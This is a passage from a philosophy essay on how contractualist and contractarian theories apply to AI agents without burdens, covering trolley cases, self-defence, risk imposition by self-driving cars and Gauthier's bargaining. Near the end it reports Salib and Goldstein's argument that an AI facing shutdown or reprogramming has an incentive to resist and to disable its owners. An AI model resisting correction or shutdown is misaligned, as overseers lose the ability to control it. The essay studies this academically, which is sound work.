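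A system that allocates a city's medical staff might have to choose among three kinds of need every hour, which a rescuer with one boat rarely has to do. According to van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, every version of the view that only relevant claims add up works for at most two competing groups. For example, suppose one person is dying, a hundred people will each lose a hand, and a hundred thousand have a severe migraine. Suppose also that the hands together outweigh the life, and that the migraines together outweigh the hands, but that no number of migraines is relevant to a death. If the system can treat only one group, then whichever it chooses, another group's claims outweigh that group's.

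Van Gils urges contractualists to adopt an alternative that puts no limit on aggregation and can handle any number of groups, because it is practicable. A developer might well agree, but a system that followed this advice would lose much of what distinguishes it from a utilitarian one, and Jones could no longer be sure that the system would free him.

### Killing one person to prevent five killings

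Constraints make the question of numbers harder, because they can forbid a harmful act even when it would prevent several others of the same kind. In a case from *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), a blog post, five people are each about to murder a different innocent victim. Protagonist may be able to prevent all five murders by killing a sixth person, but a constraint against killing forbids this. Scheffler (1985) asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?"

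*The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) divides the question of whether to kill one person to save several into two paradoxes. The rationality paradox is that whatever makes one murder wrong seems to make five murders worse. We might answer that morality requires each of us, before anything else, not to commit murder ourselves. This answer leads to the value paradox, which is that it seems inappropriate to be so concerned with one's own conduct when five other people are about to die. The answer looks even weaker for a burden-free agent, which has no personal reason to care whether it is innocent of murder.

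A contractualist can say that the constraint exists for the sake of the sixth person, not to preserve Protagonist's moral purity. Scanlon also denies that rationality requires us to produce as much good as possible. But he concedes that the reason to save a life is obvious, while it is much less clear what reason we have to respect a constraint that prevents us from saving one, and contractualism is meant to supply that reason.

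Jeffrey Brand-Ballard argued in 2004 that contractualism does not support stronger constraints than indirect consequentialism, which chooses rules for their good effects and judges acts by the rules. Several writers had suggested that contractualism could support constraints, but he thought this would be interesting only if those constraints were stronger than the ones indirect consequentialism supports. In his view, the paradox arises for any theory that defines right action in terms of the people whom acts affect, as both theories do. The sixth person has a reason not to want Protagonist to kill her, but the five have just as much reason not to want their murderers to kill them.

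The argument from security gives Brand-Ballard some support. In the town of 100,000 where 20 people a year died for lack of an organ, surgeons could save all 20 by killing four healthy people. Every resident would gain the same reduction in risk and lose the same security. A contractualist weighs the gain against the loss for one resident, and an indirect consequentialist weighs the totals for all 100,000. Totaling multiplies the gain and the loss by the same number, so both reach the same verdict.

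They can disagree if the risks fall unequally. Suppose the surgeons take organs only from the 1,000 residents whose organs suit everybody. If we assess the policy in advance, the yearly risk of death for each of these residents rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 250, while everyone else's falls to zero. The policy still saves 16 lives a year overall, which may be enough for a consequentialist. On Scanlon's 1998 theory, any of the 1,000 could reject it, because her added risk is far greater than the risk anyone else escapes. So that theory did seem to support a stronger constraint, at least in this case.

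The 2025 account makes this less certain. A resident with suitable organs bears an added risk of 19 in 5,000, so the reasons of 19 other residents, each of whom escapes a risk of 1 in 5,000, might counterbalance hers. It would take 19,000 people to counterbalance the objections of all 1,000 such residents, leaving another 80,000 who would benefit. Unless the minority can appeal to their loss of security, or show that such small reductions in risk are not relevant, contractualism now seems to have the same implication as consequentialism in their case too.

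Robert Shaver and Brand-Ballard both think that tie-breaking creates a further problem. If the sixth person's objection and one victim's objection are equally strong, the other four victims would seem to break the tie, just as Cara did on her rock. Protagonist could then be required to kill the sixth person. Even if being killed is worse than being left to die, that doesn't make the sixth person's objection stronger than a victim's, because somebody will kill each of the five if Protagonist does nothing.

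### Whether there is a tie to break

Henning (2025), in *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*, lists Mardellat among the recent defenders of constraints within contractualism. Mardellat replies to Brand-Ballard and Shaver that they overlook how relational contractualism is, since it concerns what people owe one another, not how often something bad happens. Protagonist owes it to the sixth person not to kill her. He owes the five help, while their would-be murderers owe it to them not to kill them. If the duty not to harm someone is stricter than the duty to help someone whom others threaten, the sixth person's objection is stronger than that of any of the five, so there is no tie for the other four to break.

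The reply needs an independent explanation of why the duty not to harm is stricter, or it would assume what Brand-Ballard disputes. The best candidates are the victims' reasons for wanting security and control over their bodies. These reasons do not depend on any burden on Protagonist, so the reply applies equally to an agent without burdens.

This defence may prohibit too much, however. If a single stronger objection defeats any number of weaker ones, Protagonist must not kill one person even to prevent a million murders. Mardellat acknowledges the worry that this brings contractualism objectionably close to absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences.

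Scanlon's new account of numbers relieves this worry but revives Shaver's charge. Suppose one person's objection to Protagonist killing her is as strong as *k* people's objections to his leaving them to die. Once numbers count, the constraint holds if Protagonist could save up to *k* people, but not if he could save more. If *k* is 3, he may kill one person to save five. If *k* is 1,000, he may not, but he may still kill one to save a million. Mardellat therefore needs to show more than that there is no tie, because several weaker objections may together outweigh a stronger one. Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh fewer greater ones, so he has no formula for *k*.

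A contractualist could try to avoid the question by claiming that a patient's need for a heart is relevant to how a surgeon should treat him but not to whether the surgeon may kill someone else. The patients' reasons would then not count, like the viewers' enjoyment, however many patients there were. But this would bring back absolutism, and the claim of irrelevance needs an argument. The patients' reasons can't be irrelevant merely because none of them is sufficient alone, since Ben's reason isn't sufficient alone either and still counts. They also aren't trivial, unlike the viewers' interest in fifteen minutes of football.

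A better way to estimate *k* is to ask, as Scanlon does with promises, how much an exception would damage people's security. Letting surgeons kill one person whenever this would save five would damage it badly. An exception for killing one person to stop a plague that would otherwise kill a million would almost never apply, and it would make each person much more likely to survive. People therefore have good reason to reject the exception for surgeons but little reason to reject the one for plagues. This yields a strong but not absolute constraint, though not an exact number. Brand-Ballard could still say that a careful indirect consequentialist would draw the line in much the same place.

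### Changing who dies

Henning defends the constraint without claiming that killing is worse than letting die. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one person unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one other person. Henning thinks diverting the trolley is wrong because it is no *better* than leaving it alone. Most other attempts to explain why it is wrong appeal to something especially bad about diverting it.

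He argues that rational agents change the course of events only if they expect the change to be an improvement, because they would otherwise waste too much effort on deliberation. It is therefore rational to divert the trolley only if the death of the person on the side track would be better than the death of the person on the main track. The person on the side track can reject any principle that relies on this judgment, because it treats her life as worth less than the other person's. This is so even if the person on the main track is a friend of whoever controls the switch, or if diverting the trolley would also cure somebody's sore throat.

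The constraint also applies if the agent itself sent the trolley towards its first victim. This might matter for AI systems, which can run as many copies. If one copy has endangered somebody, another copy may not rescue him by killing a bystander, even if we regard all the copies as a single agent that will have killed him if he isn't rescued.

Henning says that his defence does not limit duties of aid, since it does not make letting people die any less serious in general. It therefore fits the conclusion of the argument about burden-free agents unusually well, but it is least helpful when there are several people to save. Someone who diverts a trolley from five people towards one can say that five deaths are worse than one without ranking anyone's life below anyone else's. Henning expects many readers to accept that diverting the trolley is then permissible or even required. He is inclined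 to resist this by denying that benefits and harms to different people add up, but a contractualist who accepts Scanlon's new account would find that harder to deny.

The appeal to deliberation also raises a difficulty about machines, because a system that can compare two outcomes in a millisecond, at no burden to itself, seems to have little need for a rule that saves it the trouble. Without the rule, it could exchange one victim for another for no reason, and this would not imply that either life was worth less. The rule may still have a point, because a system that treated every equal exchange as open might switch the trolley back and forth until it was too late to help. But the person on the side track would surely object even if the system made the exchange instantly and only once. Her objection seems to come from her reasons for wanting security, not from the system's reasons for avoiding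 unnecessary thought.

### What changes when an agent has no options

An agent without options will face some conflicts that a human could avoid. A surgeon may go home after her shift, and she need not look for people she could save by harming others. A burden-free system must keep looking, within the limits set by other people's burdens. Suppose that a health service's system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and that one in 100,000 involves a chance to save several people by seriously harming one. The system would face such a choice about 36 times a year on average, while a surgeon might never face one in her career.

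This does not weaken the constraint. If the system may harm people whenever doing so would save more people, it will use that permission dozens of times a year, so the permission would reduce people's security far more than giving it to one surgeon would. The more often an agent faces such conflicts, the more reason potential victims have to reject an exception for it.

Lacking options also removes some conflicts. Suppose a repair robot stands beside the track as a trolley approaches five people. It can divert the trolley towards one person, or it can roll under the wheels and stop it. A human in the same position would not have to throw herself under the trolley, and might wonder whether she may divert it instead. The robot has no personal reason to refuse, and its owner's loss is small compared with a life. It must therefore stop the trolley with its own body, so nobody dies.

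Some other conflicts disappear when we consider several acts together. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) argues that two acts can each violate a plausible constraint even though doing both is permissible. Suppose a hospital system can move a noisy pump next to Ann's bed, which would make her lose one night's sleep but give Ben two. It can also move a noisy fan next to Ben's bed, which would make him lose one night's sleep but give Ann two. Each move alone harms one patient to give the other a greater benefit. If the system makes both moves, each patient gains one night's sleep overall.

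Huemer thinks consequentialism solves this puzzle most naturally. Contractualists can solve it too, since neither Ann nor Ben has any reason to reject a principle that permits the two moves together. An agent that makes thousands of decisions about the same people will find many such combinations, and some of them will let it do good that it could not permissibly do one act at a time. But each person must gain overall. Ann can make up her lost sleep on another night, but no later benefit can make up for the healthy man's death.

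None of this makes the duty to aid *weigh* more against a constraint. Replacing the surgeon in Transplant with a burden-free machine gives the patients no new reasons and takes none away from the healthy man.

Having no options does make a difference once harming someone is permissible. Suppose numbers count and it is permissible to divert a trolley from five people towards one. A woman at the switch may have a personal reason not to divert it, because she would have to live with having killed somebody, and that might make diverting it optional for her. A burden-free system at the switch has no such reason, and each of the five can reject a principle that lets it do nothing. So if the constraint against harm no longer forbids the system to kill the one person, the system must kill that person.

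Potential victims therefore have more at stake in the value of *k* when the agent is a machine. If *k* is too low in a principle for human beings, some people will still refuse to kill, and potential victims will sometimes live as a result. But a burden-free system that reliably does its duty will kill someone every time such a principle requires it.

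## Permissions to harm that rest on the agent's own interests

The prohibition on killing has exceptions, and some of them seem to exist for the agent's sake. A woman may kill a man who is trying to murder her. She may also drive to work, although careful drivers sometimes kill people, because avoiding every risk to others would leave her able to do very little. An agent with no life of its own to save and nowhere it wants to go may lose some of these exceptions, which would make its constraints stricter than ours. The conclusion that burden-free agents keep their constraints against harming leaves out this possibility, because it implies that the constraints stay exactly the same.

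### Self-defence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) begins with a man who tries to kill another out of jealousy. The victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade at his attacker, and nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks he may do so. The usual explanation is that the attacker is liable to the harm, meaning that he has no right against it in these circumstances.

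A contractualist has to explain the permission to kill in self-defence by comparing the victim's standpoint with the attacker's. The victim dies if the principle forbids self-defence, and the attacker dies if the principle allows it. But the attacker can avoid the danger by not attacking, while the victim has no similar way to avoid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon thinks people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. That makes the attacker's objection to allowing self-defence much weaker than the victim's objection to forbidding it.

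Suppose the jealous man instead takes a sledgehammer to a burden-free security robot, which can stop him only by killing him. His objection to being killed is still weak, since he could put the hammer down, but the robot has no objection to being smashed. Its owner objects because she will have to buy another. Her loss might justify the robot in gripping the man's arm hard enough to bruise it, but not in killing him.

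If the man attacks the night cleaner, the robot may use lethal force when nothing less will save her, because a liable attacker has no complaint against his victim or her rescuers. The robot probably must use it, since it has no reason of its own to hold back. So the robot loses only the permission to kill for its own sake.

The harder cases involve people who threaten others innocently. In one of Robert Nozick's examples, the wind blows a woman down a well in which a man is trapped. She will survive the fall but crush him unless he first vaporises her with a ray gun. Many people think he may do it, although she has done nothing wrong. Philosophers who tie liability to moral responsibility conclude that she is not liable to be killed. Jonathan Quong and others explain the man's permission by a prerogative each person has to give extra weight to their own interests. The woman has the same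 prerogative, so she may shoot back to defend herself.

Philosophers originally used prerogatives to explain why people may decline to help others when helping would burden them. Shelly Kagan objected that if I may give my own interests extra weight, it is hard to see why this would permit me only to withhold help and not also to do harm. Quong accepts that prerogatives can permit harm too. If Quong is right, removing an agent's options also makes its constraints stricter, because the same permission to favour oneself creates both the options and some exceptions to the constraints. A burden-free agent at the bottom of the well would lack such an exception and would have to let the woman land on it.

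Even Quong needs further principles to stop the prerogative from permitting too much, such as a starving man eating a baby. Since human beings have no such permission, a machine loses only permissions to do lesser harm. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a falling roof tile that would have killed her, and breaks a pedestrian's wrist, the pedestrian could hardly reject a principle that allowed this, given that she would otherwise have died. A delivery robot under the same tile should keep going straight, because only the robot's price counts against the pedestrian's wrist.

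### Everyday risks

In his 1998 book, Scanlon defends some risky activities by appealing to the burden of taking precautions. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Risks and impositions*, he considers a principle that permits projects if people take a certain level of care. Someone seriously injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject it. But those who benefit from the projects could reply that they have done enough, and that a stricter requirement would impose an "unacceptable constraint on their lives".

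Fried discusses Scanlon's example of a television company that must interrupt its World Cup broadcast to free Jones from electric shocks. The company may still build new transmission towers to improve reception, although the work will probably injure somebody just as badly. Scanlon says that the builders only fail to prevent accidents, whereas leaving Jones where he is withholds aid from someone who needs it. Fried suspects that the real difference is that we are certain about the harm to Jones and uncertain about harm to the workers. She doubts that this can matter so much, since no real act is certain to harm anyone.

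Driving raises the same problem, since a pedestrian killed by a careful driver loses far more than any driver would lose under a ban. If we judge principles by their actual results, as Scanlon did in 1998, the inconvenience of precautions could hardly outweigh that death. According to the encyclopedia, most contractualists, now including Scanlon, therefore let people assess at least some principles in advance. The pedestrian could then weigh a tiny risk of death against a lifetime of convenient journeys and the goods that other people's driving brings him.

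This second justification depends on the interests of the person at risk rather than the agent's. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all, but the virus will still paralyse one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. The second still seems the better choice for every child. A human nurse could justify giving it without appealing to her own interests, so a burden-free robot may give it too.

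Good prospects for everyone are not always enough to justify a principle, however. Choosing a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, and Scanlon originally rejected judging principles by prospects alone because it seemed to allow this. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

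The agent's interests matter more when the people at risk get nothing in return. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of modern life and dies when debris falls from a passing aeroplane. It suggests that Jeb still benefits from a general freedom to pursue one's own goals even when doing so exposes others to small risks. He uses that freedom to farm in his own way, just as the passengers use it to fly. But a burden-free agent has no goals for which it needs this freedom. Jeb could reject a principle permitting it to fly an empty plane over his farm if the flight served nobody, however small the risk.

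An agent without burdens must also take more care. Suppose a driver could make her 30-mile commute safer by travelling at 15 miles an hour instead of 30. She would lose an hour each way, or 460 hours over 230 working days, and she can fairly say that this is too much to ask. A self-driving delivery van with nobody aboard loses nothing by driving slowly and checking behind every parked car for a child. The customer waiting for the parcel and the drivers stuck behind the van may object. But at four in the morning, when the road is clear and the parcel isn't needed before noon, no one has a complaint about the extra hour.

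Some contractualists add that people who impose risks must compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) considers a version of the case in which Jeb survives but loses an arm. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so we can expect about ten victims. Endörfer argues that if we consider only people's prospects in advance, we can justify compensation only for the risk. If £500,000 were fair compensation for an arm, Jeb would get 50p. Paying ten victims in full would cost the same £5 million as paying everyone 50p, and would help Jeb much more. A burden-free pilot could not object to paying but would probably have no money, so the airline would have to pay.

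### Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons

Philosophers writing about self-driving cars have reached a similar conclusion without relying on contractualism. The problem of partiality, as they discuss it, starts from the thought that a person may normally put her own life before the lives of strangers. But a government must treat all its citizens' lives as equally valuable, so it has to decide whether to require cars to minimise harm impartially or let manufacturers or owners program them to favour the passenger. If a car may not do for its passenger what she could permissibly do for herself, different principles apply to the car and to a human driver.

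According to a related argument, autonomous weapons should meet a stricter standard than soldiers. Soldiers who kill innocent people often have at least a partial excuse, because they acted under duress or could not find out who was dangerous. A weapon cannot have an excuse. On this view, it must therefore not do even what would be excusable in a soldier, and programming it with the rules we apply to soldiers would make it too permissive.

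I think this confuses excuses with permissions. If a frightened soldier shoots a farmer by mistake, we may not blame him much, but he still wasn't permitted to shoot a harmless man. So a rule against shooting farmers is no stricter for a weapon than for the soldier. A machine's cameras can also fail to show who is dangerous, so poor information isn't a burden peculiar to human beings.

A better reason for the stricter standard, which supporters of military robots have given for years, is that a robot does not need to fire to protect itself. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, and the human sentry thinks there is an even chance that it contains a bomb. She might be justified in firing, because she could die if she waits. A robot guarding the checkpoint alone should wait, because waiting risks only the robot, while firing could kill a driver whose brakes have failed.

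The term "double divergence" refers to two supposed differences between the principles about harming for machines and those for human beings. First, human beings are subject to the same principles in traffic and in war, while the principles for machines vary with the setting, so that a car should minimise harm overall and a weapon should attack only people who are liable. Second, each machine's principles differ from those for a human being in the same situation.

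A contractualist has good reason to accept the second difference, but the first is less convincing. A car and a weapon have different jobs, as a bus driver and a soldier do, but this does not show that different basic principles apply to them. A single principle could forbid both machines from harming anyone for the machine's own sake, and allow harm only when other people's reasons justify it.

Constraints against harm might also loosen when machines carry out the harmful acts. If pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley is wrong partly because of what it shows about the person who pushes him, a robot might be permitted to push him, since its act would show nothing of the kind. Contractualism avoids this conclusion as long as the constraint rests on the man's own reasons for objecting, which are the same whoever pushes him.

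### Acting for passengers, soldiers and users

Machines usually act on behalf of people, who have lives to protect. If twenty soldiers are asleep behind the checkpoint, waiting endangers them, and the robot may have as good a reason to fire as a human sentry would. The stricter standard therefore applies in full only when an attacker could destroy nothing but the machine itself. Permissions to cause lesser harms work the same way. An AI system may buy the last ticket for a concert, disappointing everyone else in the queue, because its user wants to go, but it could not justify this by any interest of its own.

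It is less clear whether a machine may give its user's interests *extra* weight. Johanna Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) describes one difficulty, taken from Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. If owners could choose how selfishly their cars behaved, each might choose a selfish setting, though all of them would prefer everyone to choose an altruistic one. Most people are passengers at some times and pedestrians at others, so they have good reason to want cars to treat both alike. People who never travel by car have even more reason to want this.

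A passenger might reply that she would have been allowed to favour herself if she had been driving. But part of the case for that prerogative may be that it is too much to ask someone to kill herself by steering into a wall. Nobody has to do that when the car steers. The passenger can still object to dying, but the pedestrian has the same objection.

The constraint also applies when the agent acts for several people. Fried discusses two cases from Frances Kamm. In the first, a town considers letting its ambulances speed, which will save five patients for every pedestrian killed. Kamm thinks this is permissible because it improves everyone's chances in advance. In the second, the town considers preventing the driver from braking for a pedestrian whenever the delay would kill five patients inside. Kamm thinks this is wrong because, by the time the driver would brake, we know that the risk is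 no longer in that pedestrian's interest. A self-driving ambulance would make the second policy easy to carry out, but the pedestrian would have the same objection.

### Whose attitude to risk a machine should adopt

People may reasonably differ in how much risk they are willing to take, so someone has to decide which attitude to risk a machine should have. Thoma calls this an instance of the moral proxy problem, the problem of deciding whether a machine acts for its user or for the designers and regulators who determine how thousands of such machines behave.

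In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in another car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying has the higher expected number of deaths, 0.003 compared with 0.002. Thoma thinks many people would still choose to stay, to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

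A designer has to consider all the cars that will face this choice. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7%. Thoma argues that, from this perspective, choosing the apparently cautious option would be unreasonable. But she also thinks that holding users responsible for choices they would not have endorsed would be unfair, and that letting designers decide takes control from individuals in matters on which they reasonably disagree. She concludes that either answer has serious drawbacks.

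Contractualism suggests asking about the attitudes of the people who bear the risk. The person at the roadside faces a 0.3% chance of death if the car stays in its lane, while each of the two people in the other car faces a 0.1% chance if it changes lanes. Assessed in advance, the objection to staying is three times as strong as either objection to changing lanes, and stronger than the two combined. Dying in the same crash as a companion is hardly worse for either of them than dying alone. The reluctance to kill two people at once seems to belong to the driver, who would have to live with having done so. A burden-free car has no such reluctance, and its passenger's reluctance would be a poor reason to expose a stranger to three times the risk that each of the others would face.

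So the car should change lanes even if it faces the choice only once, and we don't need to add up 100,000 cases to see why. The passenger's attitude should count when the risk is her own. If one route home is ten minutes faster but slightly more dangerous for her and nobody else, the car should let her choose.

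## Social contracts based on mutual advantage

In Scanlon's theory, victims can object to a principle whether or not they have anything to offer in return. Contractarians think people accept moral rules because each of them gains by doing so, which means someone who can neither help nor threaten anybody may have no say. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tries to show that accepting such rules is rational even for people who don't care about one another's interests. If he is right about where morality comes from, an agent that cannot gain anything has a very different position from the one it has in Scanlon's theory.

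### Two orchards

Rosa and Sam own neighbouring orchards, and frost is coming. Working alone, each can pick three tonnes of apples. A neighbour's help adds four tonnes to a harvest, but the helper then picks two tonnes less from their own orchard.

| | Sam helps Rosa | Sam stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa helps Sam | 5 tonnes each | Rosa 1, Sam 7 |
| Rosa stays at home | Rosa 7, Sam 1 | 3 tonnes each |

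Whatever Sam does, Rosa gets two more tonnes if she stays at home, and the same is true of Sam. If both stay at home, they get three tonnes each when they could have had five. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and for Gauthier morality consists of the constraints that get people out of such situations. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, explains that he sees a perfectly competitive market as a "morally free zone", because people there would reach the best joint result by pursuing their own gain.

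The bargain starts from what each party would have without an agreement, which here is three tonnes. Suppose, though, that Sam burned Rosa's ladders last night to force her to accept worse terms. Gauthier borrows from Locke a proviso that nobody may better himself by worsening the situation of others, so the harvest Rosa could manage without ladders doesn't count as her starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, this is because people are unlikely to keep an agreement if somebody coerced them into their starting point.

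Each party then claims the most he or she could get without leaving the other below the baseline. If Sam helped every year and Rosa only every other year, Rosa would average six tonnes and Sam three, so Rosa can claim six. Sam can claim six too, by the same reasoning. They can't both have it, so each must give something up, and Gauthier measures how much by relative concession:

relative concession = (best possible payoff − agreed payoff) ÷ (best possible payoff − baseline)

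If both help every year, each gets five tonnes and concedes (6 − 5) ÷ (6 − 3), or a third. If Rosa helped only three years in four, she would average 5.5 tonnes and concede a sixth, while Sam would average four tonnes and concede two thirds. Gauthier's rule is to choose the arrangement whose largest relative concession is smallest, so Rosa and Sam should both help every year.

Rosa may still wonder why she should keep her side of the bargain once Sam has picked her apples. Hobbes gave this question to a character he called the Foole, and relied on a government to force people to comply. Gauthier wants compliance to be voluntary. He compares a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever benefits her most, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps to fair bargains with people disposed to do the same. Suppose constrained maximisers always recognise one another, and a straightforward maximiser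 can fool them with probability *q*. The straightforward maximiser gets seven tonnes when she succeeds and three when she fails, an average of 3 + 4*q*. A constrained maximiser gets five, so the straightforward maximiser does better only if her deceit works more than half the time.

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because of the benefits it brings in dealings with people who share it. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many commentators doubt the second step. Rosa may have been wise to become someone who keeps agreements, but this year's apples are already in her shed, and she would still have two more tonnes if she stayed at home. Michael Moehler objects that Gauthier has built morality into his account of practical reason, when he was supposed to derive morality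 from self-interest.

### An agent with nothing to gain

Now suppose a burden-free robot replaces Sam and runs his orchard. The robot doesn't mind how many apples it picks, if any. We can give its payoff any number, say ten, as long as the number is the same for every outcome. Its relative concession is then (10 − 10) ÷ (10 − 10), or zero over zero, which is undefined. The rule cannot compare the robot's concession with Rosa's, so it does not determine a share for the robot.

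Gauthier revised his theory in 2013, but the revision does not help. He stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining and replaced relative concession with proportionate gain, which is a party's actual gain from cooperation divided by her potential gain. Rosa's proportionate gain is (5 − 3) ÷ (6 − 3), or two thirds, but the robot's is again zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

We could stipulate that the robot concedes nothing whatever happens. The best arrangement would then be for it to help Rosa every year without getting help back, which looks like an unlimited duty of aid. But the robot would have no reason to comply. A constrained maximiser keeps her agreements because she benefits from being the sort of person who does, and nothing benefits the robot. It would have no reason to break the agreement either, but that isn't enough for a theory meant to show that everyone has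 reason to be moral.

The same goes for constraints against harm. Rosa agrees not to injure Sam and in return gets some assurance that he won't injure her. The robot has no use for such an assurance. Even the proviso does not restrict it, because that rule forbids bettering oneself at other people's expense and the robot cannot better itself. If it killed Rosa by driving a tractor over her, it would not have broken any rule that it had reason to accept. The robot therefore has neither constraints against harm nor duties of aid, whereas in Scanlon's theory the constraints remain and the duties of aid grow.

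An agent drops out of Gauthier's bargain only if it has no preferences that count there. The parties need preferences, not feelings, so Mogensen's Artemis could bargain over her projects. An AI that wanted only other people's good would have preferences too, but Gauthier excludes preferences about other people's interests. One reason to exclude them is that others could exploit kindness if it counted. Susan Dimock points out that this would be a particular problem for women whose upbringing has taught them to put others first. An AI that wanted only to do what morality required could not know what to ask for until the bargain had settled what morality was.

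### Why Scanlon's theory gives a different answer

Justification in Scanlon's theory is interactive, which pulls the theory towards heavy duties of aid but also protects Rosa from the robot. Gaus's test is not interactive, because it lets each citizen judge by her own standards whether a principle is better than none. Other people's reasons affect her answer only if she cares about those people or if their likely actions affect her. Scanlon adds in a footnote that Gauthier's view is not interactive either.

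This explains why the robot's lack of reasons has opposite effects in the two theories. On Scanlon's theory, the robot can reject a rule against injuring Rosa only if it has a sufficient reason to do so, given her reasons for wanting the rule. It has none, so the rule stands. On Gauthier's theory, the rule does not bind the robot, because the robot would gain nothing by accepting it.

Gaus's version could include an AI more easily than Gauthier's, because Gaus counts reasons that come from a person's moral views as well as her interests. An AI with moral convictions but no interests might therefore have reason to accept a rule against injuring people. But if it counted as a citizen, it could also block rules, so a developer could block a duty to help the poor by training a single system to believe that they deserve no help.

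A contractarian might reply that Scanlon takes too much for granted, since an egoist who doesn't care about justifying himself to Rosa may not see why her reasons should limit what he does. Scanlon accepts that he cannot derive the importance of justification from anything deeper, and he describes claims about reasons as "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)" on which his theory rests. He also thinks that the choice between his view and Gaus's is itself moral in a broad sense, because it concerns how we have reason to want to live with others. Relying on these assumptions is a real weakness if the aim is to convince egoists, but it matters much less for working out what a machine owes to Rosa, who plainly has reason to want it not to kill her.

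### Bringing AI systems into the bargain

A contractarian could treat the robot as its owner's bargaining agent. If Sam still owns it, the payoffs in the table are his, and he has as much reason as before to make a fair agreement with Rosa and to see that his robot keeps it. We already think this way about a company's negotiator, who may not care about the price of the steel she is buying.

But the robot's good behaviour then depends on how much Sam needs other people. Suppose he buys a better robot, which picks seven tonnes without any help and guards the fence at night. Rosa can no longer add to his harvest or threaten it. His best possible payoff, his agreed payoff and his baseline are all seven tonnes, so his relative concession is zero over zero too, even though he cares a great deal about apples. A burden-free machine therefore has no reason of its own to bargain, and it can remove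 its owner's reasons as well. Duties to aid would be weak even before Sam bought the better robot, because a stranger trapped in a burning car may never be able to do anything for him.

Alternatively, humans could agree among themselves on rules for AI. Rosa and Sam would both gain from a rule that neither may run a robot that injures people. They might also agree, as a kind of insurance, that every robot must warn anyone in danger. Lawrence Becker has proposed that contractarians justify care for severely disabled people through a mutually advantageous insurance scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who are healthy now would not want to pay the same premiums as people who already need care. That objection is weaker when a machine provides the help at hardly any expense to anyone, so an agreement among humans could justify quite extensive duties of aid.

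*Contractarianism and Moderate Morality*, a 2001 master's thesis, suggests a way to get constraints as well. Shelly Kagan claims that contractarian approaches are incompatible with everyday morality. The thesis responds by supposing that the bargainers want a code that respects their status as persons as well as serving their interests. People with that motive would presumably want machines to respect their status too. But this brings the theory much closer to Scanlon's, because it assumes a concern for respect from the start instead of deriving it from the bargain.

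An agreement between human beings also gives the robot no reason to comply. Rosa and Sam can agree to benefit a third party, but they can't bind one by signing a contract in its absence. Their agreement binds whoever builds and runs the robot. The more serious objection is that the rules protect only those whom the contractors need or happen to care about. Andrew Cohen has argued that contractors can give standing to others. If Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog Rosko, she comes to owe those duties to Rosko himself. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, concludes that the theory can justify equal standing for human beings in some respects, and decent treatment for many animals. Julia Tanner replies that such standing depends on what the contractors happen to want. A refugee whom no contractor cared about would have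 less protection from the contractors' robots than Rosko would.

The remaining possibility is to give AI systems something to bargain with. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations already can. They aim to prevent a catastrophic conflict rather than explain morality, but their reasoning is close to Gauthier's. They consider AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and have different goals from ours. Under present law, companies own their systems and have a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals overlap with theirs by 40% if they could have one with an 80% overlap. The system has an equally strong incentive to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be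 better off if neither did.

Salib and Goldstein rely on many small bargains between people and AI systems, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of future trades gives both a reason not to fight. Neither side has to be like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who would keep a fair agreement even if it were the last she ever made. Salib and Goldstein turn to trade because threatening an AI system with punishment would not help much when it already expects its owner to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would also be unreliable, since people could not credibly promise to go on respecting it as AI systems became more capable. A single peace treaty would not be enough either, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side could not sue.

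It does require the AI system to want something. Property rights would give the orchard robot legal title to apples it didn't care about, and its relative concession would still be zero over zero. A developer could give the robot goals, and Salib and Goldstein do not think it would have to be conscious to have them. But the robot would then no longer be burden-free, because it would have its own reasons to refuse Rosa's requests and might compete with her for land and electricity. Creating those conflicts to give the robot a motive for settling them would be a strange way to protect her.

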